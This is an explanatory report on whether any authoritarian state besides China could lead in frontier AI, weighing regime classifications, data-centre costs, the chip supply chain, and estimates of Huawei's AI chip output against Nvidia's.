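# Which authoritarian states could lead in frontier AI

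## What leading in frontier AI means and which states count as authoritarian

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, translate, work through a chemistry problem and carry out office tasks that take a person hours, unlike a system built for a single job such as playing chess or reading X-rays. A model that led the field in 2023 would look weak in 2026, so a country has to keep improving its models to stay at the frontier. An authoritarian state, or autocracy, is one where people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair multiparty elections. By one widely used count, the world had 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Only China has developers near the frontier.

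As of late 2026, the leading developers are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their closest foreign rivals are Chinese, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. Anthropic's *2028*, an essay from May 2026, describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented labs pursuing the frontier. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it competes with the Chinese labs and campaigns for stricter US rules against them. But outsiders can test the released models themselves, so the ranking of countries doesn't depend on Anthropic's account.

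### Training and running a model

An AI model of this kind is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. In the first stage, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of tokens. In a second stage, developers give the model tasks with checkable answers, such as programming or mathematics problems, and reinforce the approaches that produced correct results. Running the finished model for users is a separate process called inference.

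Both activities consume compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. For the first stage of training, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about the scale that outside analysts estimate for the leading models of 2023. Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so if the same model handles a trillion tokens a day, it uses as much compute in sixty days as its training took. Developers also use compute for experiments, which Anthropic argues are the source of many improvements in training methods. A state that wants to lead therefore needs chips for research and everyday service as well as for one big training run.

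Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than by counting chips, because a new chip may do many times the work of an old one. One H100e is the compute of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022 and performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the numerical precision common in training. A chip with twice that speed counts as two H100e. In practice a large cluster might reach 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, and at that rate 10,000 H100s would need about 70 days for the training run in the example above.

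H100e measures arithmetic speed but not how fast a chip can fetch data, which depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor. Nvidia's H20, a chip it designed for the Chinese market under US export controls, has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but somewhat faster memory, so it runs finished models rather well despite its low H100e value. The conversion also leaves out networking and software, which affect whether thousands of chips can work as one machine. A rough common unit is still useful for comparing output. Anthropic, for example, cites an estimate, in a related unit, that puts Huawei's 2026 output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

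### Following, leading and dominance

People who write about an "AI race" tend to use "winning" to mean several different outcomes, and an autocracy might achieve one without the others.

A state is a close follower when its best models trail the world's best by only months. Following is easier than leading because the follower knows which approaches worked, can build on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone may download and run), and can train its own models on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. China is a close follower now. Anthropic estimates that American systems are "at least several months ahead" but acknowledges that such estimates are uncertain.

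An AI lead means having better frontier models than any other state, by a margin measured in months. Analysts usually estimate the margin from how long the follower takes to match a level of performance the leader has reached. The result depends on which tests they use and what developers choose to release. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If labs in one country hold back their best models for longer than labs in another, a comparison of public releases will misstate the gap.

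AI dominance is an AI lead large or lasting enough that no other state can contest it. The more hopeful of the two scenarios in Anthropic's essay has the United States 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, so that China matches that year's American releases only in 2029 or 2030. China would still catch up, and until then it would keep its army, industry and nuclear weapons. Whether the American lead would amount to dominance depends on how much the United States could do with it before China caught up, and therefore on the speed of AI progress as well as the number of months.

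Anthropic's argument depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. It holds that more compute allows more experiments, which yield better methods, and that frontier models will speed up this process as they take over more of the research. On this view, a lead helps the leader get further ahead, and a one-year lead in 2028 could be worth far more than it was in 2020. The reasoning is plausible, but it is a forecast, and a follower with access to the leader's ideas or outputs would get some of the same benefit.

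In the same essay, Anthropic treats model capability as one of four fronts, along with adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability during the economic transition, and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. A government with slightly weaker models could gain more than the leader if its army, police and companies put them to use faster. A close follower can therefore be powerful, and dangerous to its neighbours or its own citizens, without leading. Whether an autocracy could lead is a narrower question, and leading has stricter requirements.

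### Which states count as authoritarian

Political scientists disagree about where democracy ends, so it helps to use one scheme and note where others differ. The most detailed comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. More than 4,200 scholars and country experts rate hundreds of features of each political system, and statisticians combine the ratings into indices from 0 to 1. Researchers use these data to sort countries into four types.

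A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the chief executive and lacks basics such as freedom of expression. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but the vote or the freedoms around it fall short of what a fair contest requires. An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections, with satisfactory levels of suffrage and freedom of expression and association. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that restrain the executive, protects civil liberties, and upholds equality before the law.

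*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies (35 closed and 57 electoral) and 87 democracies (56 electoral and 31 liberal) at the end of 2025. The autocracies are home to 74 per cent of the world's people. The United States still counts as a democracy, although V-Dem's researchers moved it from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025. Because expert ratings carry error, the true number of autocracies could be from 84 to 105.

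The boundaries between categories deserve some suspicion. In a commentary at the back of Nord and colleagues' report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators defend the underlying data but call the cut-offs arbitrary. For example, Benin is classed as an autocracy with a score of 0.49 for electoral democracy, while Nigeria is classed as a democracy with 0.50.

Most of the states that matter for frontier AI are far from that line. The table lists eleven of them with their V-Dem liberal democracy scores, which cover elections and limits on executive power, and their 2026 ratings from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*. Freedom House, an American research and advocacy organisation, scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100. Neither measure shows much about who actually governs, so the last column is based on a reading of each state's institutions.

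| State | Nord and colleagues: category | Liberal democracy score | Freedom House: score and status | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy | 0.04 | 9, Not Free | Party, with growing personal rule |
| Vietnam | Closed autocracy | 0.10 | 20, Not Free | Party |
| North Korea | Closed autocracy | 0.01 | 3, Not Free | Personalist and hereditary, with a ruling party |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 0.05 | 9, Not Free | Monarchic |
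| UAE | Closed autocracy | 0.08 | 18, Not Free | Monarchic |
| Qatar | Closed autocracy | 0.09 | 25, Not Free | Monarchic |
| Iran | Electoral autocracy, possibly closed | 0.10 | 10, Not Free | Clerics and a military corps |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 0.06 | 12, Not Free | Personalist |
| Turkey | Electoral autocracy | 0.11 | 32, Not Free | Personalist, with contested elections |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | 0.36 | 48, Partly Free | Party |
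| India | Electoral autocracy | 0.26 | 62, Partly Free | Elected party government |

Whether an autocracy is classed as "closed" or "electoral" is a poor guide to how harsh its government is, because the labels describe how rulers keep office. Russia holds multiparty presidential elections and so counts as an electoral autocracy, yet it scores below Qatar, the UAE and Vietnam, which hold none.

Nine of the eleven are easy cases because V-Dem classes them as autocracies and Freedom House rates them Not Free. The other two are less clear. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a British research company that publishes a yearly index, classes India as a "flawed democracy", according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines slides 11 spots in EIU democracy ranking* (2026). Freedom House gives India 31 of 40 points for political rights, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its voters can't change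 their government. In 2024 Indian voters took away the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party's outright majority, and it has governed with allies since. India's place on this list is doubtful, and any conclusion that depended on it would be weak.

Singapore is a firmer case. It gets only 19 of those 40 points. Freedom House's *Singapore* (2026) reports that the People's Action Party and the Lee family have dominated the parliamentary system since 1959, and that electoral and legal rules allow some pluralism but hold back the opposition. This fits the definition of an electoral autocracy well, even though life in Singapore has little in common with life in Russia.

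The datasets also differ in their totals. EIU analysts count 80 full or flawed democracies and 87 hybrid or authoritarian regimes among 167 countries and territories. They see a modest shift towards democracy in 2025, as Democracy Without Borders reports, while V-Dem's researchers see continued decline. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *More Autocracies Worldwide* (2026) classes 56 per cent of 137 countries as autocracies, but its sample leaves out the long-established rich democracies. Little of this affects the candidates for AI leadership. EIU (2026) analysts describe the authoritarian states at the bottom of their index as extremely stable, so the nine clear cases will probably remain autocracies while states compete for the lead in AI.

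### Party, personalist, military and monarchic rule

V-Dem puts China, Saudi Arabia and North Korea in the same category. That category is too broad for a question about industry and technology, because these governments choose officials and spend money in very different ways. A second classification, based on work by the political scientist Barbara Geddes in the late 1990s, sorts autocracies by who controls policy and appointments.

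In a party regime, a ruling party has the final say, which it exercises through its own committees and career ladder, and the party can outlive any one leader. In a monarchic regime, a royal family picks the ruler from its members and fills the key posts. In a military regime, the officer corps decides as a group. None of the eleven states fits that description, but Myanmar and Burkina Faso, where soldiers seized power in 2021 and 2022, come closer. A personalist regime is an autocracy in which one leader has the final say, rather than a party, army or royal family.

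Real governments mix these types, and the mixture matters most in China. The Communist Party still runs appointments, but Xi Jinping has taken much of its authority for himself, and in 2018 the legislature removed the term limit that would have ended his presidency. North Korea has a ruling party and a large army, both under the third generation of the Kim family. Iran fits no type neatly, because clerics hold the highest offices while the Revolutionary Guards, a military corps with large business interests, hold much of the power beneath them.

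A finding about "autocracies" in general may hold for only one of these types. For example, evidence that the ruler of an oil-rich monarchy can quickly commit a sovereign wealth fund to data centres doesn't show whether a personalist ruler would leave competent engineers in charge of a strategic industry.

### Why "authoritarian AI" usually means China

Most people who ask which autocracy might lead in AI already have one in mind. Anthropic's essay opens by warning that the political system in which the best models are built will shape the rules for their use, and that AI could remove an old limit on repression, the need for people to carry it out. The danger as described applies to any dictatorship, but the essay concentrates on the Chinese Communist Party as the regime "most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism" and mentions other autocracies mainly as customers for Chinese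 technology.

Writers on internet forums about AI risk also assume that the candidate is China. Some ask how human welfare, freedom and moral progress would fare in a future under the Chinese Communist Party. Others reply that China has shown little interest in ruling distant countries, and that American fears reflect more about America than about China. They are debating how good or bad Chinese leadership would be, which is a separate question from whether any other autocracy could lead.

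There are two arguments for focusing only on China. The first is that leading may take more chips, electricity, money and skilled people than any other autocracy can gather, which would rule out the other ten states on the list. The second, the filter argument, is that regimes too badly run to manage an economy cannot lead in AI, so analysts can set them aside. These arguments can rule out different states. A rich and orderly monarchy might be competent enough but lack chips, while a badly run state might have scientists, power stations and a record of building weapons that nobody thought it could afford. Is the focus on China justified, then, or have the other candidates simply had less attention?

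## What the frontier costs, and which autocracies could pay

Money is the easiest requirement to check, because the companies that own the largest AI data centres publish their spending. Amazon expects capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects $195–205 billion. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lasting assets, which for these companies now means mostly chips and the buildings that hold them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

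Even these companies are under financial strain. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was minus $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's share price fell almost 13 per cent in a day. But the cost of competing is still rising. Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* reports that Amazon's chief executive promised "meaningfully more" spending in 2027. SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models, plans to spend $278 billion that year, according to Finance.ua.

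The money pays for very large data centres. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, ranked Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts at the end of 2025. At the same power per chip, Colossus 2 could run about 470,000 of them, or a little over a million H100e. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, those chips could do the 2023-scale training run from the previous section, 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, in about fifteen hours.

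Training runs have grown too, though developers rarely publish their size. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some twenty times the 2023 scale. Newer models have probably used more, but outsiders have to infer the amount from chips, time and power, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A site the size of Colossus 2 could finish a run as large as Grok 4's in roughly two weeks and spend the rest of the year on experiments and paying users. Yearly spending is therefore a better guide to the price of competing than the cost of a single run.

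### Which states could afford it

A rough way to screen countries is to compare these costs with the size of their economies. The higher threshold is $200 billion a year, about what Alphabet spends. The lower threshold is $50 billion, enough for one data centre of about a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a site of that size costs $50–60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia.

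The table uses gross domestic product (GDP) for 2026 at market exchange rates, because states pay for imported chips in dollars. The figures for China, Russia and Kazakhstan are forecasts from the October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), as reported in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) and Zakon.kz's *Глобальная экономика*. Those for Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Vietnam and Iran are earlier IMF estimates for the same year. North Korea isn't an IMF member, so its figure is a rough outside estimate. Kazakhstan represents the mid-sized autocracies that depend on oil, gas and minerals.

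| State | GDP in 2026, $ billion | One gigawatt site ($50 billion), % of GDP | One leading firm's year ($200 billion), % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 21,550 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Russia | 2,861 | 1.7 | 7 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1,390 | 3.6 | 14 |
| UAE | 622 | 8 | 32 |
| Vietnam | 527 | 9.5 | 38 |
| Kazakhstan | 398 | 13 | 50 |
| Iran | 300 | 17 | 67 |
| North Korea | about 30 | about 170 | about 670 |

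China could easily afford to compete. Matching the spending of one American giant would take less than 1 per cent of its GDP, and matching all four would take about 3.4 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for the United States. North Korea could not afford to match even one. Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Iran could not afford to match all four, because few governments have much more than a third of GDP to spend on everything they do. Russia is a less clear case, because matching Alphabet would take an additional 7 per cent of GDP, roughly what it has been spending on its armed forces during the war in Ukraine.

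The smaller states look less hopeless at the lower bar. Building a gigawatt site over five years would cost Vietnam, Kazakhstan or Iran 2 to 3 per cent of GDP a year. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the working life of AI chips and servers at three to six years, so the first ones would be nearly due for replacement when the last arrived. By then the leaders would have moved on to much larger sites.

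The higher bar may well be too strict. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and much of what all four firms build serves ordinary cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier largely on rented data centres. Better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given level of capability about every eight months, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A state content to reach today's level two years late would therefore need about an eighth of the compute. But a state that wants to lead can't reduce its compute this way, because its rivals use the better algorithms too and put the compute they save into stronger models.

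In another respect, both bars are too low. American firms expect to recover their spending from customers around the world, and Chittum reports that Microsoft's finance chief says the company still has "demand that exceeds supply". Iran or North Korea would have few foreign customers and would bear nearly the whole cost themselves. A newcomer would also start far behind the four American firms, which by Fitzgerald's count have made over $2 trillion of capital investments in their lifetimes, although much of the older spending had nothing to do with AI.

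### Gulf wealth and cheap energy

GDP understates what the Gulf monarchies could pay, because they have large savings in sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's surplus. By estimates from 2025, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund held a little over $900 billion, Abu Dhabi's funds together held about $1.7 trillion, and Qatar's held more than $500 billion. Spending $200 billion a year would exhaust the Saudi fund in less than five years, Abu Dhabi's in about eight and Qatar's in under three. They would run out of cash sooner, since much of the Saudi fund in particular consists of stakes in domestic companies and building projects that would be hard to sell quickly. The UAE could probably pay for a frontier effort for several years, and Saudi Arabia could if its rulers gave up other plans, but neither could fund one indefinitely from current income.

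Cheap energy lowers the cost of a data centre less than one might expect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who write for the Carnegie Endowment and argue for an alliance of democracies in AI, modelled the returns on a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. For the American version, which is worth roughly $10 billion over its life, a doubling of electricity prices would cost $441 million, while a one-year delay would cost about $550 million. Developers in the UAE take about 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, which puts the UAE first in the ranking. The baseline leaves out the war between the United States and Iran, and a long conflict would push the UAE down to sixth. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates rest on many debatable assumptions.

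In the same model, oil and gas producers can't simply underbid everyone else, because chips and other computing equipment take up most of the investment and cost about the same everywhere. A government that decides to spend $50 billion on AI would mainly be buying chips, and would need someone willing to sell them.

### The chip supply chain

Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has said that money was never his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Egan quotes him to show that clever engineering hasn't made chips less important. Such bans can work because very few companies can make an advanced AI chip, and each depends on the others.

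Engineers first design the processor, using specialised software to lay out its tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that carry out calculations. The American company Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips. AMD, also American, is its main rival in the open market, and Google designs chips for its own data centres. All three rely on other companies to manufacture their chips.

To make them, a factory needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto discs of silicon called wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. Nikon and Canon of Japan make older kinds. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), points out that ASML's machines contain critical American components. This lets the US government press the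 Dutch government to refuse export licences for China.

In fabrication, each wafer goes through hundreds of rounds of printing, etching and coating. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does this for Nvidia, AMD and most other designers. Späth puts its share of the most advanced chips at 92 per cent, with Samsung of South Korea making most of the rest. The figure is approximate because it is partly based on a 2021 study, and TSMC has since opened a plant in Arizona. Its most advanced processes are still in Taiwan, partly because the island's government sees them as a deterrent to a Chinese invasion, which would cut off the chip supply to China as well as everyone else.

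A finished processor is of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's supply, and Micron of the United States makes most of the rest. The last step is advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a thin base, usually of silicon, with wiring dense enough to move data between them. TSMC also leads in packaging. At times during the AI boom, a shortage of packaging capacity, rather than of processors, has limited how many chips Nvidia could sell.

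The companies that dominate these steps are American, Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean, and none is based in an autocracy. China has firms at every step, including Huawei in design and SMIC in fabrication, but they are behind the leaders. The other autocracies on the list have at most a few parts of the chain. American export controls also reach well beyond American companies. Certain foreign-made chipmaking tools used to be exempt if their share of American content was below a set threshold, and Späth describes how Washington cut that threshold to zero.

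### Inputs that money can replace and inputs it can't

Some of the things a frontier developer needs can stand in for one another. Suppose a data centre needs 1,000 megawatts and its owner plans to get 600 from gas turbines and 400 from solar panels with batteries. If only 400 megawatts of turbines arrive, the owner can buy another 200 megawatts of solar:

power = gas + solar = 400 + 600 = 1,000 megawatts

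The replacement may be dearer or slower to build, but a rich state can pay the difference. Economists call such inputs substitutes.

The parts of a chip are complements, which means that each is useless without the others. Suppose that every finished chip needs one processor, eight stacks of memory and one place on a packaging line, and that a state can get hold of a million processors, 2.4 million memory stacks and enough packaging for 800,000 chips. The scarcest input then sets the total:

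finished chips = the smallest of 1,000,000, 2,400,000 ÷ 8, and 800,000 = 300,000

If the government doubles its order for processors, it still gets 300,000 chips and the extra processors go unused, but doubling its supply of memory gets it 600,000. Without memory it gets no chips, however much it spends on the rest. A screen based on GDP is weak because it treats a dollar as equally useful wherever a state spends it.

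A state that tries to do every step itself has a further problem. In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory of production, weaknesses multiply when a product depends on many tasks in a row, so an industry that is somewhat worse at everything can fall far short overall. As an illustration, a country that performed each of the five steps at 80 per cent of the leaders' standard would end up with 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the leaders' result.

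Few inputs are strictly indispensable. Späth notes that Chinese firms use several older lithography machines to get part of the way to the newest chips, at higher cost and with less reliable results, and that the Chinese state can cover the extra cost. Developers can also use fewer chips by improving their training methods, or rent chips in another country (remote access) for as long as the host and American governments allow it. But most of these workarounds take skill as well as money. China can subsidise an inefficient manufacturing process because it has the factories and engineers to run one, whereas Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan have no such industry to subsidise.

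Skilled researchers are hard to replace too. Späth cites an estimate that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide can build and advance frontier models, and reckons that it takes about a decade to train such a researcher. The estimate is rough because it depends on who is counted, but these researchers are certainly scarce. American companies have offered a few of them contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A wealth fund could match those offers, but it would still have to persuade researchers to move and to leave their current colleagues and computing clusters.

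### Where the world's AI compute is

As a result, the world's AI compute is concentrated in a few countries. Späth puts about three-quarters of it in the United States, 15 per cent in China and around 5 per cent in the European Union. That leaves roughly 5 per cent for everyone else, including Japan, India, Russia and the Gulf states. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give almost the same American share for May 2025 and less than 5 per cent for the European Union. They add that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, which would be more than all of China holds.

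These figures are less reliable than their agreement suggests, because they appear to come from the same survey, by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, of large clusters known in early 2025. The survey covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. Chinese owners have good reason to keep quiet about their chips, some of which reached them in breach of American rules, so China's true share could be higher. The figures also count chips by location, though the company that owns or rents them may be in another country. American firms have spent many hundreds of billions of dollars since early 2025, so the American share is unlikely to have collapsed. The exact percentages may be wrong, but they would have to be enormously wrong for any autocracy other than China to be near the top.

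Späth concludes that no state besides the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer of AI, from minerals and chips to data and researchers, however much it spends. In his view, those two compete for the frontier, and every other state does better to choose whom to depend on and to adapt open-weight models. He considers the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones largely negligible, for now, for most things a state would want to do. He argues that whether this lasts depends on how well the leading companies can stop others from replicating their models cheaply.

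The claim about everyone else is convincing. Japan, a rich democracy with a long history in semiconductors, has committed over $16 billion of public money to a single company, Rapidus, to get back into advanced fabrication, and even if Rapidus succeeds, Japan will have only one of the five steps. It is hard to see how Saudi Arabia or Kazakhstan could do all five. The claim about the two leaders needs qualifying, because neither is independent today. The United States relies on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory, and China can't buy EUV machines. According to Späth, former ASML engineers have reverse-engineered one in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, but as of June 2026 it was unclear whether it fully worked.

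The American case also shows that a country can lead while relying on foreign suppliers, as long as they keep selling to it. The UAE is trying something similar with chips imported under American licence, but it has less leverage over its supplier. The United States provides parts, software and military protection that the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would struggle to replace, so they have strong reasons to keep selling to it. The UAE offers money and building sites, which the United States could find elsewhere, though more slowly. An Emirati lead would therefore last only as long as the United States allowed it.

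China is in a stronger position because it refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in chips and many other electronic products. Späth argues that China can use them as leverage without depending on a patron. The nearest equivalent among the other autocracies is Qatar's helium, which chip factories use for cooling. Qatar has supplied about a third of the world's helium in recent years, but the United States is also a large producer.

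## China's supply of AI chips

Huawei's Ascend chips supply roughly four-fifths of the AI compute that China makes for itself. Chinese developers also buy American chips when both governments allow it, buy smuggled ones inside China, and rent others in data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia. If foreign suppliers cut China off completely, the country would depend on Ascend chips and those of smaller designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba.

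### Huawei's output in 2026

In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei's yearly output with Nvidia's by multiplying the number of chips each company makes by their speed. Its analysts expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs at most 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in a low-precision number format. Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 × 10¹⁵, nearly seven times as many. With a quarter of the chips and a seventh of the speed, Huawei would produce about one twenty-eighth of Nvidia's compute. The full calculation, which uses each company's expected mix of chips, gives a slightly smaller gap:

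Nvidia ÷ Huawei = 23,000,000 H100e ÷ 880,000 H100e ≈ 26

Epoch AI rounds this to 25. Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the favourable end of the error range. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, which gives the chip count some outside support.

Most of these chips use foreign memory or no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The table below shows Epoch AI's estimate of the mix. The last column counts an Ascend 950 as half an H100e and the older Ascend 910C as 0.76 H100e. The 910C value is from *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which takes it from Huawei's disclosures.

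| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Compute, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The rows add up to about 860,000 H100e, close to the published total. Huawei's newest chip, the 950, counts for less than its predecessor, the 910C. Many of the 910C's processors came from TSMC in Taiwan, because in 2024 Huawei got around US controls by buying roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company. For the 950, Huawei relies much more on SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, and has made the processors smaller to suit SMIC's factories.

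Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's output would be nearly 200 times Huawei's. That figure counts only the 240,000 chips in the table's third row and leaves out the 950PR, which probably uses ordinary memory from a Chinese supplier. Adding the 950PR brings the fully Chinese part of Huawei's output to about 495,000 H100e, and Nvidia's output is then about 46 times as large. The 950PR's slower memory suits the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's request, but it is a handicap when the model generates its answer, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters again for every token.

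### Old lithography and scarce memory

SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it must print each of the finest layers in several passes with older machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Both manufacturers plan denser processes, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until 2030.

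A chip designer can make up for low density with a bigger die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic), but bigger dies are more likely to contain a fatal defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies shrinks exponentially with area:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so a smaller share of them work. If 70 per cent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, the same factory would get only 12 per cent good dies at 800 square millimetres, close to the largest size that lithography machines can print. Huawei cut its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. At the same defect rate, that would raise the share of good ones from 18 to 35 per cent. SMIC's real figures may be quite different.

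For now, memory is the tighter limit. In December 2024, the US government restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), under rules that the law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI. Chinese firms had expected the controls and bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of that year. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on two Chinese producers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC.

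CXMT is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimates that its monthly capacity for HBM will go from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. As supply grows, the speed of the chips will matter more than the shortage of memory. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and an all-Chinese-HBM Huawei into the amount of usable memory each company has and the compute each fits to a gigabyte of it:

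2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

China would close most of the gap in memory in two years, but Nvidia's chips would improve so much that the overall gap would only halve. In 2028, Huawei would make the equivalent of about a million H100 chips, while Nvidia would make the equivalent of nearly a hundred million.

Epoch AI's analysts also tested assumptions that favour Huawei. If it smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only 11 per cent of Nvidia's. If China's memory industry grew faster until 2030 than forecasters expect, Huawei might make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Huawei could catch up this decade only if the forecast were wrong on several points at once.

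Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. Analysts expect its 950DT to cost about $20,000, half the price of a B300, for half the memory bandwidth, so the two chips would cost about the same per unit of bandwidth. Like the H20, China's own chips are therefore less of a handicap for running AI than for training it.

### Larger chips, larger clusters and stacked dies

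Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations, which would make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each package. This is hard to do reliably, and when a large package fails, the manufacturer loses all the processors and memory in it.

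In September 2026, Huawei brought forward some of its planned chip release dates and raised its targets. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put the new goal at a sevenfold improvement over two generations. Part of that improvement comes from redesigning the chips for less precise arithmetic, which lets the same silicon do more calculations. This helps AI developers when they can use the lower precision, but it doesn't mean that SMIC's factories have improved. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia.

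Huawei's strongest area is connecting chips. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei already sells a system of 384 and plans to ship one with 8,192 by the end of 2026. It can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection at that scale, so neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but data for distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested. How well the larger system works depends on the task and on software that keeps most of the traffic local. It could suit models with many specialised parts, only a few of which work on each token. Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders would need to judge its performance.

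Huawei's software is a more obvious weakness. Most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. The software may improve, because Chinese labs are short of chips and have good reason to help Huawei find and fix its faults.

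Huawei's longer-term plan relies on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks one processor die directly on top of another. Two layers of SMIC's transistors could in principle match the density of a much finer process. Huawei has started with phone chips and reports 54 per cent more transistors per unit of area and 41 per cent less power use. AI chips are far harder to stack because they are larger and hotter, and a stacked chip works only if both dies do. At the defect rate in the example above, about half of all two-layer phone chips would work, compared with 1 or 2 per cent of full-size two-layer AI chips. Testing the dies before joining them would avoid much of this waste, but it wouldn't solve the problems of heat and alignment.

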